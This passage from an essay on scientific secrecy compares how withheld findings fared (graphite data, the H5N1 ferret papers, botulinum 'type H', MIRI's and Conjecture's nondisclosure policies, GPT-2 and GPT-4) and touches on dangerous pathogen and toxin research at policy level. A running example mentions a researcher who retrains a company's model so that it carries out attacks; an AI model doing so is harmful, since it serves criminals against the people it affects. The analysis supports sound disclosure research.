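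Open publication also failed here, because leading physicists did not use the more accurate of two available figures. To calculate how many neutrons carbon absorbs, they had to know how strongly it scatters them. Before the war, they had one scattering figure from Cambridge, which was close to the modern value, and one from Columbia, which was nearly a fifth too low. Fermi, Heisenberg and Bothe all used the Columbia figure. Park and colleagues think that Fermi's absorption figure of 3.0 came out close to the modern value only because of other errors in his experiment. Bothe did not take the Cambridge figure into account until 1944, when he averaged the two.

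### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that can kill people but did not spread through the air between mammals in nature. The teams had altered it to spread this way between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, to review the papers.

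NSABB first recommended redaction. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted readers to learn that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, which had been uncertain until then, but not how to make such a virus. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* reports that the full details would have gone only to selected scientists.

The government could classify research as secret, but neither it nor anyone else had a workable system for giving sensitive results to some scientists and not others. Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* later reported that many people also argued that American export rules required the teams to publish either in full or not at all. If so, the law ruled out the compromise that the board preferred.

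In February 2012 the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors, heard from flu researchers, health officials and journal editors, and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

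The majority thought nobody could use the revised papers to do harm in the near future. In its view, the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The findings might also help health officials monitor wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Members feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding information they needed, and would become less willing to cooperate on flu.

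The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse, because his virus seemed to be as dangerous as the wild strain he started from. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly contagious strain before it spread, and wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones. Officials who watched for the laboratory mutations might overlook more important ones.

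Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, announced in April that publication could go ahead (Medical Xpress, 2012). The papers appeared in May and June, about half a year after the board had first advised redacting them.

### What changed the board's mind

The board reversed its position partly because clarifications from the researchers convinced most members that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Withholding the details would also have damaged international cooperation, and there was no way to share them selectively. Both would have been reasons to publish even if the danger had stayed the same. The board still called for a way to share such details selectively, and it warned that a version of the research with enough information to make a virus both lethal and airborne would need further consideration.

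The vote doesn't show that the original fear was mistaken. Eighteen experts met the authors and saw the same evidence, but they still disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do. Outsiders could not settle the dispute, because the meeting was closed and some of the evidence was not public. Even if there had been no attacks since 2012, that would prove little, because serious attacks of this kind would be rare whether or not the papers helped anyone. The result also depended on the voting rule, since Fouchier's paper would have stayed redacted if any one member could have blocked publication.

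The case offers some support for restricted review, because a fairly small group with access to the authors and the full manuscripts revised its estimate of the hazard within months. But the board's original advice had been public and set off an intense debate among scientists and health officials. The board might never have reconsidered if it had quietly persuaded two journals to leave out a few pages.

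The board also complained that it had been asked too late. By the time a manuscript is ready, the modified virus already exists, and a review can only limit who reads about it. The board wanted funders to identify dangerous research near the start of a project, and said that experiments to change how an animal virus spreads need a detailed analysis of risks and benefits beforehand.

### The botulinum toxin called type H

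In October 2013 researchers, most of them at the California Department of Public Health, reported a new kind of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism, in bacteria from a sick infant. Scientists had antitoxins for the seven known types, labelled A to G, but none seemed to stop the new toxin, so the team called it type H. They published the discovery but left out the toxin's genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before an antitoxin was ready. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that they intended to release the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin.

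The authors themselves proposed omitting the sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that sequences must go into a public database. According to an editorial in the journal, the authors had consulted several government agencies and "received approval" to publish without the sequence. The deputy editor told *Scientific American* that the journal would have been uncomfortable with the plan without the agencies' opinions.

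Seven months after the papers appeared, Korch (2014) disputed this account in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. Writing on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services, Korch said that officials had spoken to one author but had never seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. Readers who trusted the decision because they thought the government had reviewed the papers were therefore wrong about the review.

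Scientists disagreed about the omission from the start. David Relman, a member of the NSABB who had opposed full publication of the flu papers, thought the California team had done the right thing, though he did not want authors to redact papers often or casually. Fouchier thought they should have waited for an antitoxin and then published everything. He pointed out that other laboratories could not use the redacted papers to recognise the new strain. The California department replied that even partial information would help doctors diagnose and treat botulism and speed up work on an antitoxin.

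### How the account of type H changed

*Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014) was the first serious scientific challenge. Johnson, who had studied botulism bacteria for 30 years, objected strongly to the missing data but could still assess much of the team's claim from the published part. He questioned whether the team had checked that its antitoxins worked properly. He also pointed out that the bacteria made a second toxin, type B, in larger quantities, which made it hard to tell what had killed the test animals. In the team's own results, a combination of antitoxins A, B and F had protected mice, and Johnson inferred that type H was mainly a hybrid of types A and F.

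In December 2014, fourteen months after the first report, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence. No antitoxin designed for type H had appeared, but the agency knew that colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had found in unpublished tests that an existing antitoxin worked. Other readers could not tell why the sequence had become safe to release.

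The CDC group and its partners at the University of Wisconsin published their results in June 2015, in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H*. They found that type A antitoxin neutralised the new toxin. It had taken 20 months for a published test to overturn the claim that had justified the secrecy. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team had used an older and weaker antitoxin. The study also confirmed that the toxin's sequence was a hybrid, with regions similar to types A and F.

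Fan, Barash and colleagues, a group that included members of the original team, still used the name type H in *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* (2016), and reported that existing antitoxins neutralised the toxin only in very large amounts. By 2019 the group had adopted the name HA. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019), they accepted that type A antitoxin works against it, but much less well than against ordinary type A, and that a standard dose might be too little for some patients. The California team had been wrong to think that no existing antitoxin could stop the toxin, but it had good reason to worry. The 2015 correction, that available antitoxins could block it, was too reassuring.

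### Did withholding the sequence delay the correction?

The decisive test in 2015 required the bacteria rather than the sequence, because researchers had to mix the toxin with antitoxins. The California team shared the strain with federally vetted laboratories. In a commentary summarised by CIDRAP, Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised this arrangement because it let other scientists test the claim without helping criminals. But he thought the strain could have been shared sooner, perhaps even before the first papers appeared. If he is right, the slow sharing of the strain probably delayed the correction more than the redaction did.

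Keim also criticised the decision to withhold the sequence from everyone. Researchers could have received it under a confidentiality agreement, and it would have helped them understand the toxin and develop treatments. The sequence would have immediately shown the toxin's resemblance to type A, a strong hint about which antitoxin to try. Other scientists eventually had to work out the sequence themselves. Keim suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date by which the authors must release it. Either would prevent a team from using security as an excuse to keep competitors out, which he considered unethical.

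The team planned to keep the sequence secret until somebody developed an antitoxin, but one that worked, however weakly, already existed. The team withheld the sequence because it believed none existed, and the secrecy made that mistake harder to correct. A researcher who withholds a recipe because of a bug in her test would be in the same position.

The distinction between the strain and the sequence roughly applies to her case. She could let vetted testers use the retrained model without telling them how she retrained it. They could confirm that it carries out attacks, which is the claim that matters most to the company, but not whether her method works on other models or whether something else she did caused the result.

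### Comparing the cases

| | Was the hazard estimate right? | Did qualified critics have access? | Did the restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | In part. Graphite did lead to a reactor, but Germany lacked pure enough material | Yes, inside the American project, but not in Britain | Apparently, for as long as it mattered |
| Bird flu | Unresolved. The board split 12 to 6 on one paper | Yes, through closed meetings, but other laboratories could not repeat the work | No. Both papers appeared after about half a year |
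| Type H | In part. An existing antitoxin worked, but weakly | Vetted laboratories got the strain, perhaps later than they should have, but not the sequence | For 14 months, until other scientists released the sequence |

None of the three estimates of the hazard was entirely right. In the two biological cases, experts who examined the evidence after the original decision thought the danger was smaller than it had first seemed. One would expect this if people tend to withhold findings when they overestimate the danger, just as they tend to publish when they underestimate it. Two cases are too few to confirm such a tendency, and later work on type H partly reversed the lower estimate.

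Critics' access to the work seems to have mattered more than publication. Hanle found the boron even though the German project was secret. His result reached the army but apparently not the man whose experiment it corrected. The flu board revised its view after talking to the authors, and the CDC tested the toxin once it had the strain. But these critics were specialists whom someone had thought to include, except for Johnson, who criticised the type H papers uninvited.

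The longest-lasting restriction had unusual advantages. Most of the physicists concerned were in one country, they feared the same enemy, and a few journal editors controlled nearly every outlet for their work. Szilard's 1939 scheme had much the same design but collapsed within weeks because one laboratory would not join.

Three cases can't establish how often secrecy does harm. Even if three restrictions had been chosen at random and none had delayed a correction, the true rate of such delays could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate three cases without a delay would turn up about one time in twenty. These three weren't chosen at random, but are famous because people argued about them or opened the archives afterwards. Relman told CIDRAP that he knew of no definite earlier example in the life sciences but imagined that researchers had withheld dangerous findings "not infrequently".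 The record would be missing any such findings that stayed secret, along with any mistakes that nobody found because the work was secret.

Historians also can't observe what would have happened if the findings had been published, so they don't know whether Germany would have found purer graphite or whether anyone would have misused the type H sequence in 2013. The cases also differ from AI research in how hard the findings were to use. A country that learned the carbon figure still needed hundreds of tons of pure graphite, and a laboratory needed federal approval to handle the toxin. Using the researcher's recipe requires only a customer account with the company, so it would be easier to misuse if it leaked, but also much easier for outside critics to test.

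## Secrecy inside alignment organisations

Some alignment organisations have a standing policy of secrecy that covers research before anyone knows the results, whereas the physicists, flu researchers and bacteriologists restricted particular findings after making them.

MIRI, the nonprofit that had hesitated to release logical induction, announced such a policy in November 2018. Nate Soares, its executive director, called most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

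The policy mainly protected research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are hard to understand. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for AI that developers could understand and direct from the start.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares described the purpose of the work as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he could not make sense of eight plus infinity still being infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought that people's ideas about how to direct a powerful AI were still as confused as those early ideas about infinity.

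One reason for secrecy was that nobody could easily tell whether a new concept would be harmless, like interval arithmetic, or useful to capabilities research, like probability theory. Soares therefore favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

Soares also thought that this worry was stopping researchers from having ideas at all. Several of them, including Soares himself, noticed that they flinched away from a thought before they had worked out whether it could speed up capabilities. A researcher who plans to publish everything has to avoid ideas that are only probably safe, and Soares suspected that most of the deep insights were among them. MIRI tried retreats where everyone understood that nothing would leave the room without a long and irritating approval process, and researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. Under the new policy,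 they could discuss an idea first and judge its safety only when somebody wanted to release it.

Publishing also takes time. Authors have to translate half-formed ideas into language others use, and they worry about how the work will look. Soares observed that people working alone or far from their colleagues have often done the early work in a science, and that some company founders like to develop a product in secret. But he did not consider this a major reason for secrecy on its own.

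Finally, Soares did not think outsiders were missing much. He thought MIRI's current ideas were at best like Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism, which filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell condensed the ideas in them into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares also often met people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why it was doing the research.

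These reasons support different amounts of secrecy. Researchers who need privacy to think need a promise that nobody will force them to share, but they could still publish ideas that turn out to be safe. If writing papers takes too long, they could post rough notes. Only the danger to the public justifies keeping a finished, clearly explained idea secret for years. That danger is also hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders would get little from MIRI's ideas, since an idea nobody can use is not very dangerous. Soares could answer that an idea may be useless now but dangerous once someone has developed it. But other alignment researchers might have developed it too, in which case they would have lost more by not seeing it than he suggests.

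### The costs MIRI expected

Soares acknowledged that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people. Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights, and MIRI would get less scientific feedback from them. Donors would see less of its work when judging whether it deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also take administrative effort and strain relationships. Soares planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but expected most of the other drawbacks to remain in full. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably.

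Readers of Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post about the announcement, pointed out other people whom MIRI's secrecy would hurt. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on a related topic, said it would be frustrating to spend it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson was concerned about students who might join MIRI in five years and were teaching themselves from its papers. He suggested that MIRI post rough scraps once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would not need a polished paper.

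Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building up the field but sensible for an organisation concerned only with its own research. David Manheim said that people who work on preventing biological attacks have the same difficulty, because discussing their worries in public could give someone ideas. He said that having to keep what they think about separate from what they discuss is a real drawback. His comment supports Soares's account of self-censorship, though it doesn't show that a secrecy policy solves the problem.

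John Maxwell mentioned that NASA has three teams separately write software for the same task, and the final system follows the majority when the versions disagree. He thought several independent AI safety teams could likewise catch each other's mistakes. Secrecy would help keep such teams independent, much as Zollman's ring does. But somebody eventually has to compare their answers, and a team that never publishes can't be included.

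### What became of the research

Two years later, MIRI gave up on the 2017 research as its main project. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares writes that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky had too little hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because progress seemed too slow, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. He could not say whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

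In 2023 MIRI changed direction again and prioritised policy and public communication over research. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, explained in 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent disaster, while politicians and the public had become more willing to listen. He said the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. He repeated Soares's verdict on the 2017 research but did not say which of the three explanations was right.

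The failure of MIRI's secret project is only weak evidence that secrecy does harm, because most attempts to replace the foundations of a whole technology fail, whether or not the researchers publish their work. Suppose such a project has a 10% chance of success if secrecy does no harm and a 5% chance if it does. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should respond to the failure of a secret project by raising their estimate that secrecy does harm from 50% to only about 51%. Secrecy may still have hurt MIRI's project. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory or noticed that MIRI was carrying it out badly, and MIRI abandoned the project largely because it was too slow, although it had predicted that secrecy would make the research faster.

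There is also nothing to compare the project with. MIRI did not run a second version in public, and its leaders were just as pessimistic about most of other people's published alignment proposals, so by their standards open research was failing too. The project's final year also coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, when MIRI moved many of its staff to the countryside. The move seems to have helped, if anything. Researchers living together in small groups said they worked faster, and MIRI credited the move with its quicker decision to change direction.

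The harm to fundraising that Soares predicted appears to have been small, at least at first. MIRI had received about $6.4 million by December 2020 and decided it did not need a winter fundraiser. Most of the money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which may have known more about the work than the public did. A less established organisation might not be able to raise money for unpublished research.

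The policy also makes the failure harder to explain. When a public project fails, other scientists can read the papers and argue about what went wrong. Few people outside MIRI have seen enough of the 2017 research to choose between Soares's three explanations. MIRI published some theoretical work in 2020, including new mathematical models of agents and of reasoning under uncertainty, but warned that its public work was not representative of the rest, so outsiders cannot reliably judge the secret research by the published papers.

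### Conjecture's three levels

The alignment company Conjecture tried to set out exactly who may know what in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general human-level abilities, and expressly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. This makes its definition of an infohazard much narrower than Bostrom's, and gives employees grounds to object if a manager tries to hide a failed experiment by calling it a hazard.

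The company assigns each project to one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How a project moves to a more open level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the infohazard coordinator must agree |
| Private | Members of specified groups, such as the company or another laboratory | Everyone on the project must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
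| Public | Anyone | |

Conjecture's infohazard coordinator has access to every secret and private project and helps decide the secrecy level of each new one. The first coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Any employee can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. New technical work that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret, so Conjecture's default for much of its research is close to MIRI's.

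Conjecture's employees share secrets on a need-to-know basis, even with each other. The company explains that if each of thirty people has a 95% chance of keeping its secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. By the same calculation, five people who are each 95% reliable would keep a secret 77% of the time.

Limiting a project to five people also means fewer people can find its mistakes. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of noticing a serious flaw, like the ordinary reviewers considered earlier. All thirty would miss the flaw about 0.1% of the time, but all five would miss it about 33% of the time. The company accepts some loss of this kind, acknowledging that secrecy can hurt productivity and that almost all ideas are valuable only because they help other people think. It also tells employees to discuss secret and private projects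 aloud, where possible, instead of in writing. This makes leaks less likely but leaves less of a record for anyone who later wants to find out where a project went wrong.

Conjecture sometimes hides even its interest in a public idea. For example, employees should not reveal that the company uses, or would like to use, a published technique for training networks faster, because this could draw attention to the technique, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard. Any member of a private project can also veto its publication, so disagreement about whether to publish tends to keep the project private.

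Conjecture published the policy so that others could hold the company to it. It also asks employees to practise "meta-honesty", which means that they need not volunteer that they are keeping something back, but if asked directly, they should say that they are following a policy of hiding things and explain why. In Pozen's terms, this makes the secrets shallower, since an outsider knows that they exist, though ideally not how many there are.

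Enforcement of the policy depends heavily on the coordinator, who decides whether a leak was deliberate or an honest mistake. An employee who leaks a secret on purpose loses her job, while one who makes an honest mistake normally does not. Everyone who knows the secret can see how the coordinator decides, and a colleague judges the case if he is the suspect. A later version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, lists his successors by job title, beginning with the chief executive. It makes sense for somebody to know about every project, but an employee who thinks the chief executive is hiding too much has to complain to the chief executive. The company planned to review the policy every quarter, so staff at least had a regular chance to object in front of their colleagues.

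### Why people may claim too many hazards

Beren Millidge, an alignment researcher, began by supporting secrecy about dangerous ideas and turned against it after seeing how it worked in practice. In 2023 he argued, in effect, as follows:

1. Someone who keeps an idea secret gets no proper test of whether it works.
2. Calling an idea hazardous brings status, because it suggests that the person is both brilliant and responsible.
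3. Nobody else can refute the claim without seeing the idea.
4. So people claim hazards more often than they should, and never learn that they were wrong.

The argument does not assume that anyone is dishonest. Millidge says that people often skip searching for earlier work because they don't intend to pursue the idea. They may also be reluctant to test it, because an experiment that shows how to make AI more powerful is itself capabilities research. He recalls several occasions when someone finally told him a supposedly dangerous idea that had been in published papers for years, with mixed results. Failed experiments are hard to publish, so an idea that seems to be missing from the literature may be one that several students tried and abandoned.

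The first premise is the strongest. Suppose a group has a hundred ideas that would speed up capabilities if they worked, but only five do. If nobody tests them, the group will hide all hundred, 95 of them unnecessarily. A quick test that ruled out 76 of the 95 failures and none of the successes would leave 24 ideas to hide, about a fifth of them dangerous.

Whether the premise about status holds depends on where someone works. In a university, publications bring jobs and credit, so a researcher may lose a lot by withholding her best paper and has a reason to play down its dangers. That incentive to publish is missing in an organisation that rarely publishes. Millidge says that access to secret projects becomes a sign of rank there, and that leaders can defend a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share. He thinks this can encourage groupthink and, at worst, protect people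 who are abusing their power.

The harm from the extra claims depends on what people hide. Hiding an idea that would never have worked does little harm, although someone else may waste a month trying it. The harm is much greater if the idea would have helped with safety, or if the person hiding it bases important decisions on it. For example, a leader who is wrongly certain that a secret method will soon produce advanced AI may reorganise an entire laboratory around it.

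### Millidge's conditions

Millidge would accept that something is hazardous only if four conditions hold:

1. There is strong experimental evidence that it advances capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The field does not already know about it.
4. It has no particular value for safety and is purely a capabilities result.

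He doesn't oppose all secrecy. He thinks a researcher who found a completely new technique that made training a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

These conditions reverse MIRI's burden of proof. Soares wanted proof that an idea was harmless, whereas Millidge would treat it as harmless until someone had shown that it worked. Neither rule suits every kind of research. Soares's rule would keep almost every abstract idea secret. Almost none would be kept secret under Millidge's, because a theory that takes ten years to affect engineering can't meet his second condition until it is too late to hide. Testing an idea at scale also requires a lot of computing power and means telling more people about it. A small experiment would often be a reasonable compromise, since it could rule out most of the ideas that don't work.

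The last condition is the hardest to defend. The university researcher's recipe works and nobody else knows about it, but it is also valuable for safety because it shows that the company's claim is too strong. Under Millidge's conditions she could not call it a hazard, even if many criminals might use it. He was writing about ideas that speed up capabilities, not recipes for attacks, so it would be unfair to apply the condition unchanged to her case. But the same problem arises with capabilities ideas, since even a technique that makes training a hundred times faster might have some use in safety research. It would make more sense to weigh the safety value against the danger, and to publish the part that has most of the value.

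An obvious remedy is to show hazardous ideas to a group of trusted experts, who could test and build on them. Millidge thinks such a group would soon have more requests than it could handle. He also doubts that a few people who are prominent today will produce most of the insights alignment needs. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he transformed physics, and could not have done so if a few professors had kept the field's theoretical work to themselves. Similarly, most of the people who have improved machine learning since 2012 were not established experts then.

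This is a good objection to restricting a whole field to a small group. It is a weaker objection to having the group check particular claims, because a reviewer doesn't need to be a genius to spot a bug or remember that an idea has already been published. Conjecture intended this more limited role when it proposed consulting outsiders before making private work public. It named Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, among the possible choices. Such reviewers know the subject well, but they might share some of the company's blind spots.

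Millidge argues from personal observation. He does not name the ideas or count how many claims turned out to be wrong, and the claims he heard may not be typical. People would be more willing to tell him about a hazard once they started to doubt it, while someone with a truly dangerous idea might never have mentioned it. His experience shows that some claims are false, but not what proportion.

### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

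Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes how MIRI became much more secretive as its leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. Taylor's account covers the period before the 2018 announcement, so it does not describe the final policy.

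Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She says that MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post on when advanced AI might arrive, because they said that discussing the question seriously would make advanced AI arrive sooner.

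In October 2017 she had a psychotic breakdown, and she thinks these surroundings contributed to it. She had spent more than a year among people who encouraged her to consider whether a simple act like writing a blog post could destroy the world. She did not find it surprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could destroy it.

Other people disputed much of this, especially the cause of her illness. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that MIRI was not to blame and that the breakdowns she described were connected to a separate social circle, though he said he lacked hard evidence for some of his points. Taylor answered him in a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), noting that her first post's reader score had fallen from above 200 to 61 since his comment, whose own score had reached 382. The votes show that many readers found him persuasive, but few could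 have known what happened inside MIRI. His explanation also doesn't settle whether researchers could ask each other about their work.

Soares wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, and that he had found her contributions valuable. But he believed she had misunderstood some of their conversations. In one example, unrelated to the secrecy rules, he said he had described one possible plan for using advanced AI safely, and she had made it sound as if he was confident in it.

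The argument continued under Taylor's second post, where Soares said that many of her claims seemed to be rooted in truth but oddly distorted. A MIRI employee who had not worked there at the same time as Taylor thought her summaries of what other people said were more likely than not to misrepresent them. Taylor acknowledged that she had got one fact wrong, and that wanting to protect a friend from blame had probably made her write more like a lawyer. She also thought MIRI's private research was not as good as its earlier public work, though she said disillusionment might have affected her judgement. MIRI's shorter list of good publications can't confirm this, because its secrecy policy would have shortened the list whatever the quality of the research.

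The rule against asking questions worried even people who did not accept the rest of her account. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI had featured the year before, said the internal secrecy concerned her most. She could imagine good reasons for limiting some secrets to a few employees, but these rules seemed very extreme to her. She also thought the subject itself can distress people, which she saw as a reason to blame MIRI less for what happened and to take better care of people who work on the subject.

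Other readers argued about whether colleagues should keep secrets from each other. One could not see the point of an organisation that wants careful people to outpace careless ones but stops the careful people from talking to each other. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely divide up their secrets, even though they trust their staff, because trustworthy people make mistakes and can't leak what they don't know. A third suggested that an organisation should set up such rules early, since it may be too late by the time it discovers something dangerous.

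These are sensible reasons for some internal secrecy, though they apply less well to early research than to military plans. An officer can usually carry out his part of a plan without knowing the rest, but researchers often don't know whose work is relevant to theirs until they hear about it. An executive can introduce them to each other only if she understands both projects well enough to see the connection.

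### Does secrecy free thought or distort it?

MIRI claims that secrecy frees thought and the critics claim that it distorts thought, but they are partly talking about different kinds of secrecy. Soares's evidence came from closed rooms in which everyone present could talk. Taylor described an organisation in which colleagues could not ask about each other's projects. Researchers might think more freely at a closed retreat but less freely under the rules Taylor describes, so the benefits of the retreat can't justify those rules.

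The arguments for and against secrecy are also partly about different stages of research. Privacy may help people come up with ideas, because nobody has to defend a half-formed thought to strangers. Millidge's criticism concerns the later stage of judging those ideas. Someone with more ideas but fewer critics could easily end up with both more good ideas and more false beliefs.

The evidence on both sides is thin. MIRI's researchers knew they were in a closed retreat and probably knew what effect it was supposed to have, and they reported feeling freer rather than producing better work. Retreats also differ from ordinary office life in ways other than secrecy. In 2020 MIRI observed that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of their energy to novelty and a fixed end date. Taylor and Millidge wrote from memory, after becoming critical of the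 practices they described.

An experiment could separate the effect of privacy from the other effects of a retreat. An organisation could hold twenty retreats of the same length and randomly choose ten to be closed. At the open ones, researchers would expect to publish their notes. Reviewers would then judge the ideas without knowing which retreats they came from, under a promise of confidentiality where necessary. If Soares is right, the closed retreats should produce more ideas that the reviewers consider good. If they produce more ideas but no more good ones, privacy has made people talk more without improving the research.

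Testing for distortion would take longer. Whenever researchers withheld an idea, they could record how likely they thought it was to be new, to work and to be dangerous. A few years later, someone could check these estimates against experiments and published papers. If the researchers had given each of fifty ideas an 80% chance of working, about forty should work. If only twenty did, bad luck would be a very poor explanation. Millidge would expect researchers to overestimate their ideas in this way, and to do so more for secret ideas than for those they had discussed openly. Accurate estimates would greatly weaken his argument, at least for the organisation tested.

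MIRI's abandoned research could provide an earlier but rougher test. Reviewers from outside its circle could read the records in confidence and look for mistakes that a newcomer would have caught in the first year. If several reviewers independently found the same mistake, secrecy would become a much more likely cause of the project's failure. If they found none and thought the project had been a reasonable gamble, its failure would be even weaker evidence against secrecy than it is now.

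## Whether restriction undermines trust

Until somebody reads MIRI's records, outsiders have to decide how far to believe the institute's own account of its secret research. Anyone who relies on an organisation that withholds findings faces the same decision, and a common objection to secrecy is that it damages their trust in the organisation.

People trust an organisation when they are willing to rely on what it tells them. An organisation is trustworthy when it is honest, competent and reliable enough to deserve that trust. Many people may trust a plausible fraud, and few may trust a tester who is honest but blunt. Onora O'Neill, a philosopher who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that people should aim to match their trust to how trustworthy others are, rather than simply to trust more.

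The argument that restriction undermines trust runs as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot inspect what an organisation withholds.
2. The organisation often gains from withholding it.
3. So outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting the public or itself.
4. So they have less reason to trust it.

Outsiders can't inspect research that an organisation keeps secret. The organisation benefits from secrecy in some cases but not in others. Even when it does benefit, outsiders may still be able to work out its motives from its other actions.

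Withholding safety test results gives outsiders less reason to trust an AI company, especially if they already suspect it of hiding flaws. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and that the company's tests would reveal such a flaw 80% of the time. If the company publishes every result and reports no flaw, their estimate should fall to about 5%. If it publishes only a reassuring summary, and they think there is a 50% chance it would omit a flaw it had found, their estimate should fall only to 13%. If they put the chance of omission at 10%, their estimate should fall to 6.5%, nearly as low as with full publication.

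Evidence about a company's motives matters a great deal, but withholding something is poor evidence of them because a cautious company and a greedy one might both do it. To tell them apart, outsiders need to find something that one would do and the other probably wouldn't.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It published a paper and a much smaller version, and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

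OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, but it did have something to gain from publicity. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take outside investment, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Critics complained at the time that calling a model too dangerous to release was a good way to advertise it.

OpenAI's release of the model in November is evidence against one commercial motive, since a company that wanted to keep the model from its rivals would not have given it away. The release is weak evidence about whether OpenAI wanted publicity, because it had already received it. The two Brown students had also published their copy by then, so further secrecy would have achieved little whatever its purpose.

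OpenAI would have given better evidence of its motives if it had said in February what it would measure over the next six months and which results would lead it to release or withhold the model. A company worried about misuse loses little by making such a commitment, while one that mainly wants attention has no reason to make it. OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again after six months.

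### GPT-4

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, architecture and training method, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how the company had put together the training data. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", openly acknowledging that self-interest played a part. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more salient reason than safety at the time, though he expected this to change.

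His candour makes the claim about safety somewhat more believable, since someone inventing an excuse would not usually rank it second. Fear of embarrassment is also a poor explanation for the omissions, because OpenAI published a long account of harmful things that early versions of the model had done.

Safety and commercial motives are unusually hard to separate here because both are reasons to hide the same facts from the same people. The model's size would be of little use to a fraudster but useful to another AI company. OpenAI would want to hide it from that company whether it feared losing customers or feared that a race would bring dangerous AI sooner. The researcher in the running example doesn't have this problem, because the criminals she worries about are not her competitors.

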